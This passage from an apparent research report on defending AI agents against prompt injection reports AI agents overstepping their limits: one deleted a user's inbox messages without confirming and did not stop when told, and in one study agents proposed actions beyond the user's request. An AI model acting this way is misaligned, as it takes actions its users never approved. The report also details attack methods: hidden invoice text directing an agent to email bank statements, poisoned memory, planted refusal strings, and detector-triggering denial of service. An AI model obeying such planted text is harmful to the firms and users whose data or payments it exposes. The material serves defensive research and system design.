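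Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on *AgentDojo* with GPT-4o in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. In the simplest version, the whole context has one label. Once an untrusted email enters the context, the label changes to untrusted, and the software refuses consequential actions such as bank transfers. Successful attacks fell from 152 to zero, excluding cases that the benchmark misjudged. The share of tasks completed without an attack, averaged over the benchmark's four environments, fell from about 84% to 42%.

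Restricting the agent only after a detector raises a flag should reduce utility much less than restricting it whenever it reads untrusted text. At a 1% false positive rate and about 3.5 tool outputs per task, a detector would restrict roughly 3.5% of ordinary *AgentDojo* tasks. If the restriction halved the agent's chance of completing each of those tasks, overall utility would fall by only about 1.5 percentage points. All 52 of the bookkeeper's weekly runs each year involve email from outsiders, so a rule that reacts to any untrusted text would restrict all of them. With twenty messages per run, a detector with the same 1% false positive rate would raise a false alarm in about 18% of runs (1 − 0.99^20), restricting about nine a year by mistake.

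But an injection the detector misses reaches an agent with all its tools. In Liu's test, Prompt Guard 2 missed about three in ten *AgentDojo* injections at that false positive rate. Detectors can also fail completely on unfamiliar material. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), Prompt Guard 2 and a ProtectAI classifier flagged none of 19 prepared test bundles, although both flagged all three obvious jailbreak attempts.

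If the detector misses an injection, the outcome depends on whether the model resists it. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) sent the same injections to several models. Claude refused all 26 and the current GPT-5.6 models refused all 30, while earlier GPT models complied in 18 of 36 cases and Gemini models in 27 of 36. An operator who switches models could therefore get a very different failure rate without editing any code or noticing the change. A permission restriction applied to every session that reads untrusted text doesn't depend on the model or the detector.

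Microsoft's *Information-flow control* also presents labels as a way to avoid routine human approvals, which scale poorly and make reviewers less vigilant. That benefit shrinks if the labels block so many actions that the software has to keep asking for approval anyway.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule for deciding which sessions to restrict. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

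- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

The bookkeeper's agent has all three properties, since it reads email from anyone, sees the firm's accounts, and makes payments. Under Meta's rule, it needs human approval or another reliable form of validation unless the operator removes one property. The operator could remove A by letting the agent process email only from known suppliers, but this would not help if an attacker had taken over a supplier's mailbox. Removing B would mean cutting off access to the bank statements and accounts, and then the agent couldn't pay anyone. Restricting C is the most practical option. The agent could pay only accounts already on record, and email only trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

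Meta also allows a session to change its configuration partway through. An agent could browse the web without access to private data, then open internal systems after the software has switched off external communication. This change is one-way because what the agent read on the web remains in its context. If communication were turned back on, an injection in that content could make the agent send private data out.

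The rule addresses only the most damaging outcomes. A restricted agent can still give the bookkeeper a false answer, and Meta cautions that a user may blindly confirm a warning. Meta gives no measurements of security or lost utility, so the rule is best read as a design guide.

### Removing tools before the agent reads anything

An operator can do without both the detector and the label by choosing the tools at the start. *AgentDojo* includes such a defence, called a tool filter, in which a model reads the task description and keeps only the tools that seem relevant. An injection can't influence the choice because the agent hasn't read any outside text yet.

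*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the results for 76 of the benchmark's tasks with GPT-4o. With no defence and no attack, utility was 67.1%.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Tool filter | 6.5% | 69.7% |

The filter was about as secure as the classifier and did not reduce utility. In the invoice run, it would probably remove the email-sending tool, because the agent needs to read email to pay invoices but not send it. The hidden line would then fail even if no detector flagged it.

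But the filter can't remove a tool that the task needs. In Costa and colleagues' test, the filter let 20 attacks through, ten of them in banking, where the user and the attacker may both want a transfer. An injection that changes an account number would still work against the bookkeeper, because her agent must be able to make payments.

The operator can also combine these approaches in one session by applying them to different tools. For example, the operator could remove email sending from every invoice run, with almost no downside, and suspend payments only after a flag.

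### One label for the session or one for each item

A single label for the session is simple to enforce, but a session soon collects something untrusted. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a session containing a user's preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and an excerpt from a web page (untrusted and public). If all three share the most restrictive label, the whole session becomes untrusted and secret, and the software would treat the user's own preference as suspect.

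Zou and colleagues call session-level labelling sound, because it never treats untrusted material as trusted, but unusable, because it restricts far too much. Their system instead labels each item that the agent saves to memory. It splits the conversation into segments with known sources, finds the segments that support the item, and gives the item the least restrictive label those sources allow. An attacker might get a label that is too lenient by writing text that blurs the boundaries between segments. Zou and colleagues accept this risk because a separate layer limits the files and network addresses each tool can reach, whatever the labels. They argue for this trade-off but do not test it experimentally.

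Costa and colleagues measured a version of it in their system, FIDES, which labels each field of a tool's output. When an email arrives, the software stores its untrusted fields, such as the subject and body, and shows the agent only their names. The agent can pass a stored field to a tool without reading it, or send a question about it to an isolated reader. The context remains trusted until the agent reads a stored field. The operator can also set different rules for each part of an action. In the invoice run, the amount could come from the invoice, but the account number would have to come from the firm's records.

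The table gives utility on *AgentDojo* without an attack.

| Environment | No restrictions | One label for the whole context | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Both restricted versions stopped every attack that Costa and colleagues counted as genuine. FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks on average than the single label, but it did much worse on travel tasks. Many travel tools are safe to use after the agent has read untrusted text, so the single label rarely blocked them, while FIDES still made the agent work with hidden fields.

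Much of the loss in utility with FIDES comes from this extra difficulty. With hidden fields but no refusals, average utility fell from 84% to about 61%, and enforcing the policies reduced it to 50%. Stronger models handle the hidden fields better. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

Other losses would occur with any model. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment, but the policy forbids letting untrusted text direct a payment. In one chat task, the agent made the context untrusted by listing all the channels, even though the user had already named the right one.

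The agent can also avoid a restriction by looking at less evidence. In one task, the agent had to change the user's password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. It judged the transactions by their trusted amounts and dates and never opened the untrusted descriptions, so the software let it change the password.

Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that an *AgentDojo* attack targets, so no attack could arrive through a mislabelled field. Their zero shows that the enforcement works when the labels are correct, but the test didn't examine whether an operator can get the labels right. Nikolić and colleagues' agent followed some attacks when a single field lacked its label.

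Labels that follow the route of the data can also raise false alarms. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared a FIDES-style baseline with their own system, NeuroTaint, which also considers what the text means and how it influences the agent's decisions. On 400 scenarios, the baseline scored an F1 of 0.522 and NeuroTaint 0.928. The baseline flags any report written after a web search, including harmless ones. Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint targets, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. NeuroTaint also analyzes logs after the run, so unlike FIDES, it can't decide whether to allow an action.

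Dividing work among agents can reduce the loss of utility without finer labels. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that giving sensitive tools to specific agents can have this effect overall. The bookkeeper's firm might have one agent that reads email and another that makes payments. The reading agent would have to send checked fields, because a free-text message would contaminate the payment agent too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats how large a labelled unit should be as an open problem, and suggests that signed documents from a verified source could justify looser labels.

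### Harm done before the flag

A restriction affects only later actions. For example, an agent that pays one invoice per message has already paid twelve when the detector flags the thirteenth message. If the detector missed an injection in the fourth message, some of those payments may have gone to the attacker.

The operator can reduce this risk by having the agent read all twenty messages before it pays anyone. But a flag on any message then holds up all twenty payments instead of eight. Reading first makes more sense when there is a check on account numbers, because most of the payments could then still go through.

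If the agent has already acted, someone has to review everything it did after the suspect text entered its context. This requires a record that the agent can't alter. *AgentKernel* proposes keeping signed logs of each tool call, with its inputs, time and result, and comparing them with the agent's stated plan. The comparison would reveal, for example, an agent that claimed to have paid a supplier but hadn't.

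NeuroTaint can help narrow the review. It replaces the suspect text with neutral content and checks whether the agent would still have taken the same action. If the agent would have paid the sixth invoice anyway, the fourth message probably didn't cause that payment. The analysis adds an average of about a quarter of a second per unit of the run.

A method that needs fewer resources uses only the pattern of tool calls. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) trained a small classifier on tool-call logs to find actions that stored memories may have influenced. It can list candidates for investigators, but too many are likely to be false alarms, and investigators would also need to check recipients and message contents. None of these methods can recover money already sent to a thief.

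### Poisoned memory

Many agents save notes for later sessions, and an injection can get into them. If it does, and the restriction ends with the session, a later session that reads those notes starts with all its tools and the attacker's instruction in its memory.

In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) measured this risk on two agents, OpenClaw and Claude Code, running on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each cell is an average over three models.

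| Agent | Instruction saved to memory | Data leaked in the same session | Data leaked in a later session |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 73.7% | 61.0% | 55.5% |
| Claude Code | 66.9% | 32.0% | 81.7% |

On Claude Code, the later sessions leaked data more often than the instruction reached memory, so they appear to have started with already-poisoned memory. With one model, Claude Code leaked data in 6.4% of the original sessions and 70% of the later ones. Watching the original sessions for harmful actions would have revealed very little. A warning in the prompt often kept the instruction out of memory, but it gave limited protection once the instruction was there.

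The attack is therefore easiest to stop when the agent tries to save something. In Zha and Wang's design, the agent's notes go into a separate store that the software never loads automatically. The software moves a note into trusted memory only if it has an approved format and source, a limited scope and authority, and an expiry date. The agent could save a supplier's usual payment date, but not an instruction about what to do the next time it pays that supplier.

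Any saved file also has to keep its label after the session ends. In an example from Cai and colleagues, the FIDES-style baseline loses track of a confidential forecast because the agent saves it in one session and uses it in another. NeuroTaint stores the label with the saved forecast. Zha and Wang's software also prevents an agent from reading a contaminated file while the agent still has high-risk tools. The restriction therefore lasts as long as the file does, and it can spread because any file written in a restricted session is contaminated too.

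If the flag comes after the agent has saved something to memory, the operator has to clean that memory. Marking an entry as revoked may not be enough. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) studied agents that kept acting on revoked memory entries. In 62 runs, a first agent made an unsafe decision based on such an entry and recorded the decision in a journal. A second agent, asked an ordinary question, repeated the decision in 42 of those runs. When a filter removed revoked entries from what the second agent retrieved, it still repeated the decision in 13. The journal may explain these remaining cases, because it records the decision in a new entry that nobody has revoked.

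The bookkeeper's operator should therefore remove the original note and everything the agent has written since reading it, including notes that other agents have copied. If the detector flags an invoice three weeks late, the clean-up covers three payment runs, and the operator has to restore the supplier details saved in that time from the original records.

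## Warning the user or asking for approval

Several of the responses described so far require a person to act, for example to release a withheld invoice, approve a payment to a new account, or restore supplier details that an agent changed after reading an injection. Software can involve that person by showing a notice, requesting confirmation or handing over the task.

### Notices, confirmations and hand-overs

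After a notice, the agent keeps working. A confirmation pauses one action until the user approves or refuses it. In a hand-over, the agent stops and the user completes the step, or the rest of the task, themselves.

| Form | In the invoice run | What it assumes about the bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A banner reports the flag on the thirteenth message while the agent pays the other suppliers | She sees the banner in time and can undo anything the agent has done since |
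| Confirmation | The email with the bank statements waits for her answer | She reads the request, has the facts to judge it and doesn't approve out of habit |
| Hand-over | The agent stops and she pays the invoice herself | She has the time and skill, and knows how far the agent got |

Unlike the labels that some systems put beside flagged text for the model, all three depend on what a person notices and knows.

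A notice disrupts the work least, but it prevents nothing unless the person acts on it. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) added small flags to 45 people's chatbot conversations for two weeks. The flags concerned problems such as overconfidence and flattery, not prompt injection. Nearly all the participants reported being more aware of possible harms, but this didn't necessarily lead to visible changes in their behavior.

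A confirmation works only if software outside the model blocks the action until the user approves it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. Her instruction was only text in the model's context, so nothing forced the agent to wait. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

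Handing a step over to the user takes the agent out of it altogether. If the bookkeeper pays the thirteenth invoice herself through the bank's website, an injection in the agent's context can't change the payment. But she can still fall for a false account number printed on the invoice.

### What people noticed in HAT-Lab

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how often people notice that an attacker has compromised their AI agent. They built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab and paid 303 people to use an agent there for tasks such as choosing the best job candidate from a set of CVs. Each person did three of nine scenarios.

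Every scenario contained an attack. In five, a document or web page contained hidden instructions for the agent. Three others exploited the agent's memory, and one used a false tool description. In the scenario closest to the invoice run, a malicious email made the agent send personal information to the attacker and then delete the evidence. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and the attacks worked in 98.9% of trial runs.

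After each task, Li and colleagues asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. They counted "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving the attack. To count as identifying it, a participant also had to describe correctly how it worked. Each participant saw one of three safeguards:

| Safeguard | Perceived the attack | Correctly identified it |
|---|---|---|
| One disclaimer at the start | 8.6% | 2.7% |
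| An icon and a reminder beside every reply | 20.0% | Between the other two |
| An alert that interrupts on suspicious output and requires acknowledgement | 25.0% | 17.2% |

The paper's headline figures, 8.6% and 2.7%, both come from the group shown the disclaimer, which only 24% of them noticed. Across all 303 participants, the perception rate was 14.1%. These percentages may count tasks instead of people, because the paper elsewhere lists 85 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack.

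The interrupting alert did best, but three quarters of the attacks still went unnoticed. Some of its advantage may also come from how Li and colleagues counted "unsure" answers, which people are more likely to give just after an alert about suspicious output. The study had no attack-free tasks, so it couldn't measure how often an alert makes people suspect an agent that is working properly. The rise in correct identification is better evidence that the alert helped. The paper also gives inconsistent group sizes. It describes three groups of about 100 people but reports results for groups of 183, 60 and 60, and only the second set of sizes gives the overall 14.1%.

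Alerts helped most when participants could easily check the output. When the agent wrote cover letters, perception rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert. When it answered questions from the web, perception rose from 9.8% to 50%. In the email scenario, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. If the 60 people in the alert group were divided evenly among the scenarios, that 15% is three people out of 20. The email agent's work would have been hard to check because the agent had deleted the messages that revealed the attack.

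Li and colleagues also found that participants who missed the attack often reported more trust in the agent afterwards, especially if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants seem to have taken the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them. The study had no group without a safeguard, so it's unclear how much of the increase came simply from using an agent that seemed to work.

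A vague warning could therefore harm the bookkeeper. If she finds nothing wrong on the visible page and carries on, she may trust the rest of the run more than she would have without the warning.

### What the 93% approval rate shows

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, which Anthropic links to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. However, Anthropic doesn't separate harmless requests from harmful ones in this figure.

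A careful user would also approve nearly everything. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9%, and someone who never reads the approval prompts approves 100%. Users refuse 7% of requests, which suggests that they read at least some of the prompts. The 93% approval rate doesn't show how often users approve harmful requests, which is what matters for security.

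*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use AI programming agents, gives more direct evidence that attention lapses. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so knowing about the danger doesn't ensure careful review.

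Approving without looking can also be a deliberate choice. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may watch the work as a whole instead of checking each request. That can catch a programming agent going wrong, but an email containing bank statements will already have been sent by the time anyone interrupts.

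Some approval prompts don't give users enough information to judge the request, however carefully they read it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about coding agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

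### Habituation to browser warnings

More than a decade ago, researchers also asked whether browser warnings work. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt analyzed over 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's security certificate warnings. They concluded that warnings can work.

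Chrome's certificate warning was the exception, as users continued past it 70.2% of the time. According to WeLiveSecurity's *warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013), the researchers thought that either users were ignoring valid warnings or Chrome was annoying them with invalid ones. A click-through rate alone can't show which explanation is right, and the same is true of the 93% figure for Claude Code.

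Habituation is the weakening of a response to something a person sees repeatedly. A later study, *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured it with brain scans and eye tracking. In a passage that appears in Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018), the study reports that people looked less at repeated warnings within a single session, and that activity in the visual areas of the brain also fell. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to stop the decline over a working week. A warning that changed its appearance each time held attention much better, even with only four versions.

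Changing a warning's appearance may keep people looking at it, but they still need enough information to decide. Akhawe and Felt also recommended showing fewer alerts, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*.

### Showing the consequence of an action

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what information helps in an approval request. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. An injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a user who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

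The approval screen in their interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, shows the user's original instruction word for word, the exact action and recipient, the combined effect of this action and earlier steps, and links to the events that support that account. In the example, the screen shows the user's limit and the explanation that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows". The facts come from a separate recorder that logs what the agent did, because an agent under an attacker's control could describe its actions falsely.

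Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each make 12 approval decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
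| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two interfaces contained the same facts in a different arrangement. After adjustment, the difference between them was 7.9 percentage points in the Ledger's favour, but this is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People also approved slightly fewer harmless requests and took twice as long as they did with the short description.

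The first row suggests that the 93% approval rate for Claude Code is a poor measure of how often users approve unsafe requests. The volunteers in that row approved 91.7% of harmless requests, close to the Claude Code rate, and more than half of the unsafe ones. If only one request in 1,000 had been unsafe, their overall approval rate would have been about 91.6% whether they approved half of the unsafe requests or none.

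An attack spread over several steps is harder to explain on one screen. When violations depended on a chain of intermediate files, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the Ledger. The Ledger also relies on its monitor to find the connection between steps. In a separate test, the monitor caught 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alerts on 120 harmless cases.

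When the same monitor blocked actions automatically, the number of runs in which one agent carried out unsafe actions fell from 52 of 120 to 6, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. When a monitor can decide this well, asking a person to decide instead may reduce security. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases where the monitor lacks evidence.

### Asking less often

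Yan tested whether people could cut the number of approval prompts by setting rules in advance. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, and the agent proposed them without an injection.

One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model reviewed the actions. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

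The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they didn't make people safer. The group with rules had a block rate for excessive actions 20.1 percentage points lower than the group that reviewed everything, and 14.5 points lower than the model. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

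The group with four rules per person had 35 members, who faced 245 excessive actions in total. By this calculation, about 60% of the actions went ahead, compared with about 40% when people reviewed every action. An injected request to send bank statements may look stranger than an agent overstepping its task on its own, which would make it easier to refuse. Still, a user who answers every prompt is clearly not a reliable barrier.

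The study doesn't establish why people with rules approved more. They may have relaxed because they thought their rules protected them, as some HAT-Lab participants did after seeing warnings.

A detector can also reduce how often the software asks for approval. If the software asks the bookkeeper to approve each of twenty payments a week, she answers 1,040 questions a year. At one injection per 1,000 messages, about one of them concerns a real injection. If the software asks only when the detector assumed earlier raises a flag, she answers about six questions a year, one of them about a real injection. At the 33 seconds that the Ledger took per decision, she would spend more than nine hours a year approving every payment, or about three minutes answering only the flagged questions.

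If the software asks for approval only after a flag, the user isn't asked about injections the detector misses, and she can still approve unsafe requests. Suppose, as before, that the undefended agent follows half of all injections and the detector catches 69.4%. After a flag, the software asks the bookkeeper about every risky action. If she approves unsafe requests as often as volunteers did with the short description, the attack success rate is about 34%. At the Ledger's approval rate, it is about 24%, compared with 15% for a system that blocks every flagged injection. Her real approval rate for unsafe requests could be lower, since she knows her suppliers, or higher, since she rarely sees an attack.

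### A warning for the flagged invoice

A poor warning about the thirteenth message might read:

> Potential prompt injection detected (risk score 0.91). The agent wants to continue. Allow or deny?

The bookkeeper may not know what a prompt injection is, and she can't tell which message caused the warning or what continuing would allow. The invoice she can see looks normal. She will probably press "Allow" because that gets the suppliers paid.

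A better warning gives her something to check:

> The agent has paused at message 13 of 20, an invoice for £4,200 from Harlow Print. The message contains white text that you can't see on the page. That text tells the agent to email your last three months of bank statements to an address outside your firm.
>
> You asked the agent to pay the invoices. It has not sent any statements. It has paid 12 invoices, and seven others are waiting.
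>
> Skip this invoice and pay the rest / Show the hidden text / Stop

The good version applies three findings from the studies above. The bookkeeper can compare the hidden request with her own instruction, as volunteers could in Hossain and colleagues' better interfaces. She can check the claim in seconds by opening the hidden text, which matters because HAT-Lab's alerts had little effect where checking was difficult. The quickest way to continue her work is also safe for this message, so a hurried click does less damage. Nobody has tested this wording, so its advantage over the poor version is a prediction.

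The software should write the account of what happened from its own log, because the agent may be under the attacker's control. If the warning simply reproduced the hidden text, the attacker could include a sentence such as "Your IT department has approved this request". The software should show the hidden text as a quotation, with no working links, and keep it apart from the warning itself. A summary written by a model would carry a similar risk, since the injection might influence it.

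When an invoice has a changed account number, the warning should show the account number on file beside the new one and tell the user to phone the supplier on a number they already have, because a phone number printed on the invoice could be the attacker's.

### What current agents ask

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They connected the chatbots to a test Gmail account and asked them to draft and send an email. They gave the desktop agents access to a folder.

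| Agent | When it asked the user |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Before every action that a permission covered, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | The testers found no permission settings for its remote browser |
| Claude chatbot | Depended on a setting for each tool: always allow, blocked or needs approval |
| Claude Cowork | Asked for access to folders and for deleting files |
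| Codex | Asked by default, with an optional automatic reviewer for the whole session |

Some of these controls did not work as a user would expect. When set to "needs approval", the Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, and a log entry marked the action as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. Drafting a requested email does little harm, but the user would still reasonably expect to be asked. Claude Cowork kept a permission in old sessions, and the testers found no way to withdraw it within the app.

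In ChatGPT's agent mode, the agent controls a browser on a remote computer. It took actions there, including opening Gmail, that would have needed permission in chat mode. Michael and Roesner found no point at which the user could approve or refuse an action. An agent like this would have to resist the hidden line in the invoice without the bookkeeper's help, unless another safeguard stopped the attack.

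Michael and Roesner could observe only what the agents did, and makers change these products often, so the table may already be out of date. They also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from academic papers, and found only six that clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. This matters after a flag, when the bookkeeper may want to cancel a permission she gave the agent the week before.

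### Who can answer

The best person to ask is the one who knows whether the request is legitimate. The bookkeeper knows that she never asked the agent to send bank statements and that the firm's accountant sometimes requests them. An administrator won't know this, but may understand prompt injection better and can see patterns that she can't, such as the same hidden line arriving in ten colleagues' inboxes on one morning.

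Technical knowledge alone may not help users notice attacks. In HAT-Lab, IT professionals perceived slightly fewer attacks than other participants under all three safeguards. Li and colleagues suggest that the professionals judged the quality of the agent's work and took its process for granted. But these participants were using the agents to complete tasks, and an administrator whose job is to investigate flags might do better.

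It therefore makes sense to let the bookkeeper decide whether to skip an invoice, and the administrator decide whether to release a message with hidden text, change the detector's threshold or block a sender. The drawback is that a supplier may wait a day for an administrator to reply.

If the payment run starts at two in the morning, nobody can answer, so the software should treat silence as a refusal. It can then end the run, as Claude Code's auto mode originally did after repeated denials, or continue while refusing the suspect actions. For example, it could hold the thirteenth payment and make the others under tighter permissions. In the morning, the bookkeeper would find a list of held payments with the reason for each. She would still need to answer before any payment deadline, so a firm that runs its agent overnight should schedule the run at least a working day before payments are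 due.

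## Attackers who trigger the detector on purpose

The bookkeeper's list of held payments would normally contain a few accidental false alarms and, occasionally, a real injection. It could also contain messages that someone wrote to trigger the detector. Anyone who can put text in front of the detector can set off the operator's chosen response, and some attackers' only goal is to do so.

At the rates assumed earlier, accidental flags would disrupt about five of her weekly runs a year. An attacker who sends one suspicious email a week could disrupt all 52 with little effort. A more accurate detector doesn't solve this, because the email can contain a real injection, which a perfect detector would always flag. If a flag ends the run, the attacker may get the bank statements when the detector misses the injection, and stops the payments when the detector catches it.

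### What the attacker gains from each response

If the software ends the run when it detects an injection, an attacker can cause an outage by triggering the detector. One email that arrives before the payment run can leave twenty suppliers unpaid. Denying single actions causes much less disruption, because a check that compares each action with the bookkeeper's request should still allow her ordinary payments. But an agent that partly obeys the injection could reach a limit on repeated denials, such as the one in Claude Code, and so interrupt the run anyway.

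Withholding lets an attacker hide someone else's document from the agent. This is easiest when the software treats a web page and the comments below it as one document. Suppose the firm asks its agent to compare three printing companies, and an attacker posts a comment under one company's page that sets off the detector. The software withholds the page, and the agent compares only the other two companies. A critic's article could drop out of an agent's research in the same way, and neither the company nor the critic would find out.

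Redaction lets an attacker change what a document means. A seller could make the filter cut an unfavourable clause from a contract, so that the agent's summary omits it but the version the customer signs still contains it. If the filter deletes everything after a match, as SPILLWAY does, one sender could also remove other people's messages.

An attacker gains the least from triggering the detector when the software responds by adding a warning label or using an isolated reader. A warning label might make the agent distrust a rival's offer, but the agent can still see the offer. A false alarm causes some delay and loss of detail if the software sends only flagged documents to an isolated reader, and has no effect if it sends every document there.

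Restricting permissions after a detection can disable tools for the rest of the session. If the detector flags the first of twenty messages, the assistant loses its email and payment tools for the other nineteen, and the restriction can spread to later sessions through saved files.

With user warnings, the attacker uses up the bookkeeper's attention. If the software asked her only after a flag, she would normally answer about six questions a year, but one planted message a week raises that to about 58. If the planted messages look harmless to her, she learns to ignore flags and may approve a harmful request.

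### Experiments with forced refusals

The early experiments tested safety filters, which refuse harmful requests, rather than injection detectors. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, searched for short texts that would make such a filter reject harmless requests. Text of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, an open filter from Meta, reject more than 97% of them. The attack succeeded less than 16% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o.

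The attacker in this study had to alter the template that a user's software adds to every request, for example by breaking into the user's computer. An attacker who can only send an email has less control. Zhang, Xiong and Mao tested two mitigations, which reduced false alarms, but the filter then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests.

Retrieval systems are easier for an outsider to reach. They search a collection of documents and give a model the closest matches to the user's question. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, planted text that made the model itself refuse to answer. The attack succeeded more than 60% of the time in many settings, with an average of less than one planted text per question. GPT-4 refused 79% of the questions from one collection and about 25% from each of the other two. The attack worked better when the model received more documents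 per question.

Newer models resist that method. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried it on GPT-5.2 with the same three collections, and it succeeded 2.0% to 5.6% of the time. Their own method succeeded 68.5% to 94.5% of the time, using one planted document per question and no feedback from the target system.

They also tested a defence in which Meta's Prompt Guard screened each new upload and withheld suspicious documents from the collection. This cut one older attack's success rate with GPT-5.2 from 87.7% to zero on questions from one collection. The new method still succeeded 62.1% of the time on average across nine models and three collections. Its documents contain no instructions, so an injection detector has little to flag. Withholding flagged uploads therefore protects a shared collection against cruder attacks, as long as the screen discards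 only the flagged upload.

### Text planted to stop an AI from reading

People have since done this outside the laboratory, sometimes by exploiting a feature meant for testing. Anthropic published a string that made its Claude models refuse, to let developers test how their software handled a refusal. According to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, anyone who could get the string into a model's context could stop the session. The refusals continued on every later turn until the software removed the string from the conversation history. Anthropic tells developers to reset the conversation after a refusal. It had disabled the string by May 2026.

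Some people put the string on their pages to keep AI systems away, as a post on the blog Aphyr describes. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reported that Wikipedia's editors banned an AI agent called Tom, which had been writing articles there. In clawtom's *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), the agent describes what happened after someone put the string on its Wikipedia talk page. Every scheduled session that read the page failed without an error message, and finding the cause took twelve hours. The logs showed policy violations, which suggested that the agent was misbehaving. Removing the Wikipedia task didn't help at first, probably because the string was still in the context saved from earlier runs. These details come from the agent itself, and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* mentions only an attempt by one editor.

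Malware authors have a stronger reason to stop an AI from reading. In 2026, the security company ESET found a script that a Russia-aligned group had used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script made a request that AI models are known to refuse, apparently so that an AI scanner would stop before it reached the harmful code. ESET doesn't report that this fooled any scanner. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026) includes an analysis of a similar case, which concludes that the trick can work on systems that feed raw files to a model first. Scanners that use fixed rules or watch how a program behaves are unaffected.

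If the scanner's software treats a refusal as "nothing found", the malware gets through. ESET recommends that a lack of output trigger further checks, and that no single model have the authority to declare code safe.

### What a refusal tells the sender

An attacker who sees a refusal learns that the system caught the text. They can change the wording and try again, as the testers of CommandSans did when they could see which words it had deleted. A numerical score helps an attacker more, because it shows whether each change brought the text closer to evading detection. A refusal can also reveal which company's model the system uses, as Frichette notes about the test string.

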